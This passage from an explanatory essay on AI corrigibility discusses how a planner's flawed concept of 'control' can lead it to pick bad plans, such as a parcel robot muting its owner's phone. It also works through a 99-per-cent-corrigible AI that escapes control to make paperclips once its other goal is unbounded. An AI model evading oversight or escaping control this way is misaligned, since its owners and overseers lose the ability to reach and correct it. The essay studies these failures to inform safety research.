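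This is a good answer to the worry that the AI will deceive itself on purpose, but a planner can also choose a bad plan because its concept misclassifies the plan. Byrnes acknowledged this with another example, in which Sally's colleague Ahmed also wants to save the rainforest. They may disagree about whether the rainforest would be saved if every tree and animal were moved to another planet, or if an exact computer simulation replaced it. Each could think the other was exploiting a flaw in their shared goal, even though both were sincere.

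Suppose the parcel robot learned about control from owners who kept in touch by phone. It might judge that its owner is in control whenever the phone is switched on and in its bag, even if the phone is muted. If muting the phone saves time, the robot's search will then choose to mute it, even if the robot has no desire to deceive anyone.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the real quality of plans and the recogniser's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, that plan's score is about 3.5 above average, but half of that is error, so its real quality is only about 1.8 above average. With 10,000 plans, the winner scores about 5.4 above average and its real quality is about 2.7 above average. More search makes the robot more overconfident but still improves its choices. If a few plans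 have enormous errors instead, more search mainly helps the robot find those plans. Turner's objection is strongest in this second case, which is probably more realistic for an AI that can come up with plans unlike any its concept has been applied to before.

### Training for corrigibility itself

Harms told Wiblin in October 2025 that empirical work on corrigibility was lacking, both in training runs and in benchmarks. Hudson's gridworld experiments, published in 2026, trained agents to accept shutdown, but these agents used a transformed version of an ordinary goal. The results describe the agents' behavior and don't show what their networks had learned to aim at.

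Harms would train models by rewarding things like being willing to shut themselves down or give up power. He thinks current training pushes the opposite way, because it also rewards models for carrying on and acquiring resources. He expects even a model trained for corrigibility to learn proxies for it, but hopes that a model that comes close to corrigibility would still help people find its flaws.

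Harms told Wiblin that nobody would know in advance whether such a near miss was near enough. He imagined an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent interested in paperclips. If its plan evaluator takes a weighted average, and perfect corrigibility scores 1, a plan to stay under control scores 0.99, while a plan to escape and make paperclips scores 0.01 times its paperclip score. The AI stays if the paperclip score can't exceed 1, but if that score increases with every paperclip, the AI escapes once it expects a paperclip score above 99. So a small weight is safe only if the other goal's score is also limited.

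Good behaviour in training isn't enough to show what a model has learned. The maze network, for example, could do well in training by going to the top-right corner, because the cheese was always nearby. Similarly, a parcel robot might learn to turn back when its phone rings, or to do whatever pleases its owner. Either would look like corrigibility if turning back always pleased her in training. She could tell them apart by calling the robot back when letting it finish would please her more.

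She could also borrow Mini and colleagues' method. If researchers could find the activations that track whether the phone works, they could edit them so that the robot registers the battery as dead. A robot that aims to stay reachable by its owner should then go to charge the phone, while one that has only learned to answer calls would carry on to the post office.
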